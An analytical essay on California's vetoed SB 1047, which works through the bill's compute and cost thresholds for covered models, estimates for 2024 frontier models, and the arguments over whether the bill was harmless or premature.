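# Did California's SB 1047 cover any AI model that existed in 2024?

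## What the bill counted as a covered model

In 2024, supporters of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large AI models, said that no model at the time was large enough for the bill to cover.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to put in place cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.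 The developer could not have released the model while the risk of such a harm was unreasonable.

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 the next day, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected partly to sorting models by size at all, arguing in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

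In an analysis dated 18 June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". That is a little weaker than saying that none existed, since a company could have trained such a model without announcing it. Either claim can only be checked against the bill's definition of a covered model, which changed several times during the year.

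### Operations and dollars

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters as it processes data. Each arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number performed during training is the model's training compute. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and an opponent of the bill, compared training compute to the amount of steel in a car, which is a poor guide to what the car can do but does distinguish a sedan from a truck.

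Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed, although the abbreviation "FLOPS" often stands for operations per second. Midha's interviewer confused the two. The bill used both measures, placing separate duties on operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

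In the version that reached the governor, a newly trained model had to meet two conditions to be covered:

- **The compute test.** Training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.
- **The cost test.** That quantity of computing power cost more than $100 million at the average market prices of cloud computing when training started, as the developer reasonably assessed them.

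The law firm Foley (2024) noted that the bill's computing threshold mirrored the one in President Biden's earlier executive order on AI. California added the dollar condition.

The bill covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million. The two limits coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. At higher prices, any model that passes the compute test also passes the cost test. At lower prices, $100 million buys more than 10^26 operations, so a model has to exceed that larger number to be covered, and the number rises as computing gets cheaper.

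### What went into the $100 million

Midha thought the dollar figure was hopelessly vague. In the interview, which his firm posted on 19 June 2024, he asked whether it included researchers' salaries, data purchases, earlier training runs, human feedback, or the cost of someone else's model that a company had built on.

In the text of 5 June, the California Legislature tied the $100 million to the cost of "that quantity of computing power", meaning the operations counted in the compute test. The sum therefore excluded salaries, data purchases and the wages of people who rate a model's answers, since none of these is computing power. The Assembly committee's analysis, published the day before Midha's interview, also referred to models that cost over $100 million "in computing power to train".

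His question about earlier runs was better, because no clause settled it. The natural reading leaves out a discarded experiment, since it does not train the model that the company eventually releases. Later training of the same model by the same company seems easier to classify. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a long explanation of the bill's final version, the blogger thezvi interpreted the $100 million as including a developer's own costs for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on additional data).

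The cost test used average market prices rather than what a company had actually paid, even if the company owned its chips or got a large discount from a cloud provider. The developer estimated the cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable. The Attorney General, who would have enforced the bill, could presumably have disputed an implausible figure.

The June text used prices "at the time of training", which is ambiguous for a run that lasts months. The committee's version used prices at the start of training instead, and the final bill kept that change. This helped because the first duties fell due before training began, and a developer needed to know by then whether they applied. The developer still had to predict how many operations the run would take.

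The bill also used training cost to cap penalties. For violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million.

### Fine-tuning a model that was already covered

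A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million in cloud computing. The company then became the new model's developer. This route applied only if the original model was already covered, regardless of how much fine-tuning the company did.

A modified model that fell short of the fine-tuning threshold was generally a "covered model derivative", and the original developer remained responsible for it. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives. Read literally, the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million, which excludes all cheaper fine-tuning. This was probably a drafting error, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanation of the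 August version, described a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

The fine-tuning threshold had gone through two earlier forms. Under the 5 June text, a model stopped being a derivative once somebody had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original, so a company needed to know that original figure to apply the rule. Amendments of 20 June replaced the percentage with a fixed 3×10^25 operations. That is 30 percent of the compute for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the earlier threshold, but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27. As original models grew, responsibility would therefore have passed to the modifier after proportionally much less fine-tuning.

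The $10 million condition was not yet in the text that the California Legislature printed on 3 July. A package of amendments added it in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, said it was added because people who build on openly released models often cannot tell how much fine-tuning a model has already undergone. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the amended bill as counting only a company's own fine-tuning, and as giving the company no duties as a developer if it spent less than $10 million on that fine-tuning.

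### What an agency could change

The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute figures for initial training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the deadline, the figures of 10^26 and 3×10^25 would remain in force until it acted. The June and July versions gave this power to a new office, the Frontier Model Division, which the August amendments removed from the bill.

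The agency could not change the dollar amounts. These would rise with California's consumer price index from 2026, and the Assembly committee stressed that only the legislature could otherwise alter the $100 million. The agency could have narrowed the bill as much as it liked by raising the compute figure, but the dollar amounts limited how far it could broaden the bill. Even if it had lowered the compute figure to 10^25, a model whose training compute cost $60 million would still have been exempt.

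### From "or" to "and"

Before June 2024, the bill had no cost test to protect cheaper models. It was introduced under a slightly different title, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on the benchmarks, or standard tests, commonly used for leading models. A further clause covered models that fell short on one particular benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability".

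The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted in its analysis of the 20 March text that the words "in 2024" had been left in the definition by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. By 16 April, the California Legislature had a version that applied the compute test to models of any date. That version also included an alternative test, which covered a model if its training compute was large enough that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

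Critics thought this alternative had no limit. The newsletter From the New World complained that the benchmarks were unspecified and that the bill would cover a startup that found a more efficient way to train, even if it stayed below the compute limit. The second complaint was sound because training methods improve. Matching the performance that took 10^26 operations in 2024 takes fewer operations each year, but the bill's standard was fixed at 2024 performance, so the clause would have covered smaller and cheaper models over time. The clause would also have been hard to apply if, as supporters claimed, no model of 10^26 operations existed yet, because developers would have had no test scores to compare their own models with.

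Midha was still making the efficiency argument on 19 June, and he directed it at the 10^26 figure. The argument fails there because a fixed operation threshold does not cover a model that achieves the same performance with fewer operations. Only the similar-performance clause covered such models, and it had already been removed.

Early versions of the bill let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" for a covered model that was no more capable than either an uncovered model that plainly lacked dangerous abilities or another model that was already exempt. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi argued that this dealt well with models that the definition caught needlessly, since a developer behind the frontier only had to point that out. But the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury, and From the New World described the choice as either risking a felony or taking on the full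 burden of compliance. The exemption probably reassured small companies less than its defenders supposed.

Wiener gave way on the definition, announcing at a town hall event that covered models would also have to cost at least $100 million to train. The newsletter Transformer, in *Wiener*, reported his explanation: "We're not looking to cover startups." The text of 5 June removed the similar-performance clause and required a model to pass both the compute test and the cost test. Previously, a model over 10^26 operations was covered whatever it cost. Thezvi, who supported the bill, called this change "The Big Flip" and regretted it, because the old definition would have grown stricter over time, while the new one would loosen.

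The Senate's 32–1 vote in May was therefore a vote for the broader definition. The claim that the bill covered no existing model also changed meaning. In April it depended partly on a guess about benchmark performance, but after 5 June it depended only on two numerical thresholds.

### Four invented models

The table applies the final definition to four imaginary models. The prices are invented as well.

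| Model | Training compute | Price per 10^18 operations | Cost of compute | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2×10^26 | $0.80 | $160 million | Yes |
| B | 1.2×10^26 | $0.60 | $72 million | No |
| C | 8×10^25 | $1.50 | $120 million | No |
| D | 5×10^25 of fine-tuning on an uncovered model of 4×10^25 | $1.00 | $50 million for the fine-tuning | No |

Model A exceeds both limits. Model B exceeds the compute limit but not the cost limit, and would have been covered under the April text. Model C exceeds only the cost limit. B and C could not have started training when the average price of compute was the same. A model can exceed the compute limit alone only if 10^18 operations cost a dollar or less, and the cost limit alone only if they cost more.

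Model D does not qualify by the second route because its starting point was not a covered model, even though its fine-tuning is well above 3×10^25 operations and $10 million. Counting both rounds of training together would not make it a covered model either, since they come to 9×10^25 operations and, at the same price, $90 million. If the company had spent the same $50 million on fine-tuning model A, it would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that followed.

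## Whether any released model crossed both thresholds

As far as public evidence shows, no model released before the veto crossed both the compute and cost thresholds. The highest compute estimate for any of them is about half the threshold. Several probably crossed the cost threshold, however, so some versions of the claim were wrong as worded, even though the bill would have covered none of these models.

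### Versions of the claim

When Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the bill in February, it wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that systems at the 10^26 threshold "would be substantially more powerful than any system that exists today". Wiener was more careful by the summer. In *California is eyeing legislation that would make AI firms ensure their systems*, an Associated Press story of 2 July, Nguyễn (2024) quoted him telling a hearing that the bill was about models that, "as far as we know, do not exist today".

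The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection hedged in the same way in its analysis, with the phrase "not yet known to exist". But later in the analysis, staff dropped the hedge and wrote that a covered model would need roughly ten times the computing power of "any model that exists today".

The law firm Orrick (2024) made the narrower claim on 19 July that "no publicly disclosed models" surpassed the compute threshold. This version is the easiest to defend because it doesn't address cost or models that companies had not disclosed.

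The Associated Press left out the compute threshold instead. Nguyễn's story said the bill applied to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and that no current model had "hit that threshold as of July". ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, published after the Assembly vote in late August, repeated that sentence without the month. It gave the threshold as "$100 million in data", which was not in the bill.

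### Compute

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Roughly two of the six are for making a prediction, since the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results. The other four are for working out how to adjust the parameters.

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

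Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13), or about 3.8×10^25 operations, which matches Meta's reported figure. That is 38 percent of the bill's threshold of 10^26. To reach the threshold with a model of this size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

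Meta's figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training to make the model follow instructions would add to the total, but the model would have reached the limit only if that training used more than one and a half times as much compute as pre-training. Meta described its procedure for the later stage as relatively simple.

The rule can give misleading results with rumored inputs. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024), a Fortune article, reported guesses of 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4, and the Assembly committee cited a leak that put its training data at 13 trillion tokens. Applying the rule to the larger guess and the leaked figure gives 1.4×10^26 operations, which is over the limit. However, the rule should count only the parameters that a model uses on each token.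 Some large models, reportedly including GPT-4, are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, avoided this problem by estimating GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of training. Its estimate was 2.1×10^25 operations. The table gives its estimates for leading models released by September 2024, from a list it compiled in 2025.

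| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 | Basis of the estimate | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0×10^25 | 50% | Hardware details and benchmark scores | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8×10^25 | 38% | Parameters and training data | High precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8×10^25 | 38% | Benchmark scores | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.6×10^25 | 36% | Benchmark scores | Low precision |
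| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0×10^25 | 30% | Hardware, training time and company statements | High precision |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1×10^25 | 21% | Hardware and training time | Low precision |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1×10^25 | 21% | Cluster details, an earlier model and benchmark scores | Low precision |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 1.6×10^25 | 16% | Benchmark scores | Low precision |

The estimates based on benchmark scores are the weakest. Epoch took models whose compute it knew, fitted a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, and used the curves to estimate other models' compute from their scores. It then tested the method by leaving out known models and estimating their compute the same way. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0.

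GPT-4o would have crossed the compute threshold if it used 2.6 times as much compute as Epoch estimated, and the range allows for an error that large. But in the seven checks that Epoch lists individually, the method overestimated compute five times, and its largest underestimate was by a factor of about two. So GPT-4o was probably below the threshold, but outsiders could not be as sure of this as they could for Llama.

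Claude 3.5 Sonnet can more safely be placed below 10^26 operations because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it cost "a few $10M's" to train. That many operations would have cost several hundred million dollars at the time. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the closest call in the table, since it would reach the compute threshold if Epoch's estimate were too low by a factor of two, although Epoch at least had some hardware details to work with.

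There is no estimate for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in preview on 12 September, seventeen days before the veto. Epoch did not apply the benchmark method to o1 because reasoning models use extra computing when they answer, which raises their scores. It judged only that OpenAI had probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

These figures conflict with the Assembly committee's statement that the most advanced models used "roughly a tenth" of the limit, which would be 10^25 operations. GPT-4 used about twice that and Gemini 1.0 Ultra about five times that, and both were released well before the committee's analysis of 18 June.

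Part of the gap comes from the committee's source, an April 2024 post about Llama 3 by the investment firm Factorial Funds. The largest Llama 3 model available that month had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3×10^24 operations, or 6 percent of the limit. Llama 3.1 405B, which used six times as much compute, came out five weeks after the analysis. Staff may also have been rounding to the nearest power of ten, which would be fair for GPT-4 but not for Gemini. They were right that no known model passed the test, but the largest model was short of the limit by a factor of about two, not ten.

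### Cost

When asked at an MIT event whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost more than that, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He did not elaborate.

Altman's statement appears to contradict the Associated Press, but he did not say what he was counting, and estimates of GPT-4's cost vary widely depending on what they include. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run used up $40 million of hardware value and energy. This is an amortized cost, which includes only the part of the chips' value lost during the run. Adding experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning brings the hardware cost to $90 million, excluding staff. Buying the cluster outright would have cost $800 million. Altman's figure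 is easy to reach if he meant the whole project, including salaries, which the bill did not count.

The bill measured cost by the price of the training compute at average cloud rates. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, used a similar measure. Working with Epoch, the institute used cloud rental prices to estimate training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By these estimates, GPT-4 may well have fallen short of the cost threshold despite Altman's remark, while Gemini Ultra was well over it.

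Cottier and colleagues warned that cloud prices overstate what developers pay, because the big companies own their hardware or rent it under private agreements. Their estimates based on cloud prices were, on average, about twice those based on amortized costs. The gap was far wider for Gemini Ultra, at $191 million in cloud prices against $30 million amortized, because Google makes its own chips. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of what Google spent, but the higher one is closer to what the bill's cost test measures.

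Epoch estimated costs using the prices of each developer's most likely cloud provider around the time the model was released, whereas the bill called for average market prices at the start of training. A model estimated at $107 million could therefore fall on either side of the bill's $100 million threshold, but one estimated at $191 million would fall below it only if the cost under the bill's method were almost 50% lower than Epoch's estimate.

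The following year's edition of the index added two models from the summer of 2024. Tom's Hardware reported that it estimated training costs of $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $107 million for Grok-2. These estimates are also based on cloud rental prices, according to Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*. Dividing each cost by Epoch's estimate of the model's training compute gives an approximate price per operation.

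| Model | Cost at cloud prices | Implied price per 10^18 operations | Passed the cost test? | Passed the compute test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $78 million | $3.70 | Probably not | No |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $191 million | $3.80 | Probably | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $170 million | $4.50 | Probably | No |
| Grok-2 | $107 million | $3.60 | Too close to say | No |

These prices are around four times the one dollar at which the bill's two thresholds coincide, so $100 million bought only about a quarter of the compute needed to cross the compute threshold. A model that just crossed it would have cost about $400 million. Wiener's office was right in February that such a model would cost over $100 million, and at these prices any model that crossed the compute threshold would also have crossed the cost threshold.

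The Associated Press's statement that no current model had reached $100 million in computing power was probably false when it first appeared on 2 July, since Gemini Ultra was already out and Stanford had published the $191 million estimate in April. Llama 3.1 405B made the statement even harder to defend by late August. The story's readers would still have been right to conclude that the bill covered no known model, because Gemini Ultra and Llama both fell short of the separate compute threshold.

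### The three models in Andreessen Horowitz's letter

On 2 August, Midha's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), wrote to Wiener that "at least three existing models" exceeded the threshold of 3×10^25 operations in the bill's fine-tuning clause. A footnote cited Epoch and named Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, as a likely third, GPT-4.

The firm mistakenly applied the threshold for fine-tuning an already covered model to the compute used to train these three models originally. The threshold for original training was 10^26 operations, and Epoch estimates that all three models used half of that or less.

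GPT-4 is a doubtful example even on the firm's reading, because Epoch's current estimate of 2.1×10^25 is below the fine-tuning threshold. The footnote also described the Gemini figure as based on published data, but Epoch had estimated it from hardware details and benchmark scores. Of the three developers, only Meta had published a training compute total for its model.

The firm's complaint that the fine-tuning clause applied "regardless of training costs" was better founded, since the August amendments had not yet added the $10 million minimum. But the clause still applied only if the original model had passed the $100 million test.

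In its letter, the firm also disputed that the cost test protected small companies. It wrote that training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million even for early-stage startups, and noted that many had raised more than that from investors. This is weak evidence, because investors' money also pays for staff and data, and often for more than one model, while the cost test counted only the compute for a single model. At the prices above, a startup that spent $100 million on compute for one model would have reached about 2.5×10^25 operations, far below the compute limit.

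### What outsiders could not see

Most of this evidence is guesswork about released products. Meyer noted that OpenAI and Google did not disclose what their leading models had cost, and Epoch had to infer the compute of GPT-4o and the Claude models from test scores. Under the bill, the developer's own count of operations would have mattered, and only the developer would have had it. Orrick's phrase "publicly disclosed" fits Llama well but is of little use for GPT-4o, because OpenAI released that model without disclosing its compute.

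The federal government may have known more, because the executive order with the same compute threshold imposed reporting requirements, as Orrick noted. The reports were not public, so California's legislators could not use them to check the claim.

Models still in training are a bigger gap. In July 2024, Amodei said that training runs costing around $1 billion were already underway, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). He had been predicting models at that price since the previous August. As head of Anthropic he was well placed to know, though his figure might have included more than compute. At about four dollars per 10^18 operations, $1 billion buys 2.5×10^26 operations. Even if only half the money went on compute, such a run would have passed both thresholds by the time it finished.

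Whether a half-trained model "exists" depends partly on how the word is defined. But the bill's duties began before training did, so its developer would have had to comply months before the public could have identified the model. Wiener's qualifier "as far as we know" leaves open the possibility of such training runs.

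## What the claim was used to prove: harmless or premature

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that the bill would burden almost nobody because it covered no existing model. Many opponents concluded from the same claim that California had no reason to legislate yet. As far as the public could tell, the claim was true of the models of 2024, but the bill would have governed models that companies had yet to train, so neither conclusion followed from the claim alone.

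### The case that the bill was harmless

Wiener (2024) made the supporters' case on 20 May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. He argued that the safety duties fell only on a company training a model more powerful than any in existence, and that only large, well-funded companies would train such a model. He concluded that almost everyone who developed applications or open-source models (models that anyone can download and modify) would face "literally no requirements at all".

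Wiener's figure of $100 million was still a prediction about price in May and became a condition only in June. On 1 July, Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, told the two investment firms that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". That was an overstatement, because the definition didn't exempt young companies, and a startup with several hundred million dollars to spend on computing could have trained a covered model. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, wrote more cautiously on 11 August that the threshold excluded "the vast majority of AI developers". On their website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the sponsors likewise promised most startups "little or no new duties".

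The claim also gave little reassurance to a company planning its next model, since the duties began before training. Andreessen Horowitz argued that no developer could know before training whether a model would be covered, so all of them would have to build in a shutdown mechanism. This argument is unconvincing because a company has to budget for computing power before a large training run, and only one planning a run near the thresholds would have been in real doubt about whether its model would be covered.

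Wiener also argued that startups already faced broader liability than the bill would create. Under ordinary tort law, anyone harmed by a model of any size can sue its developer for carelessness, whereas only the Attorney General could have sued under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users limit such claims, citing a California rule on purely economic losses. But most people hurt in an attack on a power grid would have no contract with the developer. The firm's stronger point was that the bill would add requirements to existing law, such as written safety protocols, annual reviews and outside audits.

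### Who would have answered for a modified model

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the duties extended beyond the original developer. The definition of a covered model derivative set no minimum for changes other than fine-tuning, so the firm concluded that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. That would have included startups building on open models.

The firm was right about the definition of a derivative but wrong about who owed the duties. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text, which places the safety duties on "the developer", meaning whoever initially trains a covered model or fine-tunes one on a large enough scale. The definition was much the same in the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in June, well before the firm's letter. A startup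 that connected a covered model to a search engine would have made a derivative without becoming a developer.

Fine-tuning could make a company a developer, but only at great expense. Calvin presented the $10 million minimum as the protection for small companies. The other condition, a minimum of 3×10^25 operations, protected them far more, since that much compute would have cost around $120 million at about four dollars per 10^18 operations. The $10 million minimum would have mattered only if prices fell a long way or the state lowered the compute minimum.

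The same arithmetic weakens a reassurance that supporters gave to companies releasing open models. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*. In it, Gandhi wrote that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning also had to pass a compute threshold. At 2024 prices, a company that spent $20 million would not have reached it, so the original developer would still have been responsible for the result.

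| What a company did | Who had safety duties under the final bill |
|---|---|
| Trained a covered model from scratch | That company |
| Built an application on a covered model | The original developer |
| Gave a covered model new tools or combined it with other software | The original developer |
| Fine-tuned a covered model for $20 million at 2024 prices | The original developer |
| Fine-tuned a covered model for $150 million at 2024 prices | The company that did the fine-tuning, for the new model |
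| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B or another uncovered model for $20 million | Nobody |

According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the only others with obligations were operators of large computing clusters and developers' contractors, and the contractors' obligations concerned whistleblower protection. The inclusion of cluster operators counts against the claim that the bill would affect no existing business. Even if nobody had yet trained a covered model, they would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train one and assess what those customers intended.

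### Startups that built on other companies' models

The bill could still have hurt startups that had no duties under it. Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, pointed out in a letter to Wiener on 7 August that small companies had access to advanced models only because bigger companies had made them available. She wrote that if the original developer was liable for misuse by others, the "natural response" would be to stop releasing open models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or distribute open software and models, expected the harm to fall on researchers and small businesses.

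The objection is about who the bill would hurt, while the supporters' argument is only about who would have legal duties under it. The final text gave developers a reason to be wary of open release, because it required them to take reasonable care that derivatives of their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company can't supervise or recall a model that strangers have downloaded, but it can at least cut off a dangerous user if it keeps the model on its own servers.

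It is much less certain how strongly developers would have reacted. Lofgren's evidence was that Meta had withheld an advanced model from Europe because of European rules, but that was one decision under different laws. Mozilla and its co-signers compared open models to a word processor that someone uses to write a ransom note, but the bill covered only catastrophic harm and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere. Startups could have kept using Llama 3.1 405B because it was below the compute threshold, though they might have lost access to a larger successor.

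Critics also worried about the shutdown requirement. In a commentary quoted by CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that people would hesitate to build on programs that someone else could delete. Wiener replied that the requirement ended once a model left its developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the text included the limit "controlled by a developer" for derivatives but not for covered models themselves. Wiener's reading was still better, because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. The final text resolved the question by adding the same limit for covered models.

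After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) criticized the bill's narrow reach. They told the Assembly's speaker that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms might influence the rules to protect their own power. That can happen in any industry with a few dominant companies. But they suggested helping small firms meet the same requirements as large ones, which makes sense only if small firms have to meet them. Other opponents were trying to prevent that.

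### The case that the bill was premature

Opponents argued that nobody had seen the harms and that nobody could yet test for them properly. They seldom argued outright that the bill was premature because it covered no existing model. Wiener himself had given them grounds for that argument in May, when he wrote that the most powerful models of the day lacked the hazardous capabilities and that the next generation "probably won't" have them either. If the bill covered only models that did not yet exist, and even the first of those would probably be safe, opponents could reasonably ask why it was urgent.

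Lofgren called the duties "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science". She saw little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill did not address. On 15 August she and seven other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy".

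Business groups repeated both points. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote on 22 August that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work. But if federal agencies were already doing similar work, it can't have been far too early to start. *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from the technology trade associations SIIA and CTA, objected more specifically. It argued that the bill assumed developers could assure the safety of their models, and therefore that standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse, which it said was "simply not the case".

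Wiener answered Lofgren that anyone who waited for completely clear standards would never legislate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency whose guidance Lofgren said did not yet exist, had published a detailed draft in July. The largest developers had also promised the White House and a summit in Seoul that they would run similar tests.

Those promises are good evidence that some testing was possible, but not that the tests worked. A laboratory can test whether its model helps people make biological weapons and still miss the danger. How much this matters depends on what the bill required of a developer whose tests found nothing. The summer's drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, which is hard to give with immature tests. The final version required reasonable care, which developers can take even with imperfect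 tools, so the trade associations' objection of 30 August was better suited to the earlier text. The final version also required developers to consider NIST's guidance but not to follow it.

The promises also raise the question of why a law was needed. Wiener answered that companies may drop voluntary commitments when their leaders change or competitors press them. That seems right to me given companies' incentives, and it doesn't depend on any model having already caused harm.

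The better reply to the charge that the bill was premature is that its duties began before a model was trained. A legislature that waited for the first covered model would have been too late to require precautions before that model's training, and if the developer had released it openly, no later law could have recovered the copies. This justifies acting before a dangerous model exists, but it doesn't show how long before. If dangerous models had been ten years away, California would have lost little by waiting for better tests.

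By August, supporters were saying the danger was closer. Wiener cited experts who thought models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons. Gandhi wrote that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical", and that existing systems had already given practical help with acquiring such weapons. This answered Lofgren but was hard to reconcile with Wiener's letter of 1 July, in which he defended the compute threshold as a way to leave out models known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. If models below the threshold were already dangerous, the bill was too narrow. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* by basing their support on the risks of the next generation of AI.

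### Covering nothing and covering too much

Some opponents argued both that the bill addressed imaginary dangers and that it threatened a large part of the industry. Eight groups did so in a single letter, posted by the technology trade association NetChoice (2024). They called the harms "entirely theoretical" and complained that it was unclear which models the bill covered. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) dates the letter to 28 August.

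The two complaints are compatible if they refer to different times. A law can cover no models in 2024 and many in 2027, and it would cover too much if ordinary models passed the thresholds long before any model became dangerous. An opponent making this argument needs to forecast how quickly training runs will grow and give some reason to think the larger models will be safe. The coalition's letter cited an academic study that concluded language models pose no existential threat because they can't acquire new skills on their own. That is little evidence of safety, since a person could use a model to plan an attack without the model learning anything new.

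The coalition argued that the bill's scope was uncertain because big customers negotiate their own terms for cloud computing, so nobody could determine an "average market price". But a model just over the compute threshold would have cost about $400 million at 2024 prices, so even a 50 percent error in the price would have left the cost well above $100 million. The difficulty would have become serious only after prices had fallen much further.

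Supporters could consistently say that the bill would burden nobody at first and protect the public later. But it could protect the public only by imposing duties on somebody, so the absence of covered models in 2024 could not show that the bill would stay harmless.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom adopted neither argument in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is hard to reconcile with the view that any such law was premature. Like the opponents, he demanded evidence, and he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

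He objected mainly to the bill's use of size to decide which models it covered. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the covered ones. The bill also took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, so it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

The point about small models is correct, since a model trained with 10^25 operations would have been exempt however dangerous it was. But the bill used size only to decide which developers had to assess their models. Whether a developer could release a covered model then depended on the risk of critical harm. Newsom overlooked this second step when he complained about basic functions. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also disputed how stringent the standards were, since developers mostly had to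 have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

Newsom's reasoning also implied a broader law than many of the bill's opponents wanted. To catch dangerous small models, California would have had to examine small developers, including the startups that Andreessen Horowitz and Lofgren hoped to protect. Lofgren nevertheless welcomed the veto, saying in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data. California legislators kept a compute threshold in SB 53 the following year. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

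## Whether the bill would soon have covered many models

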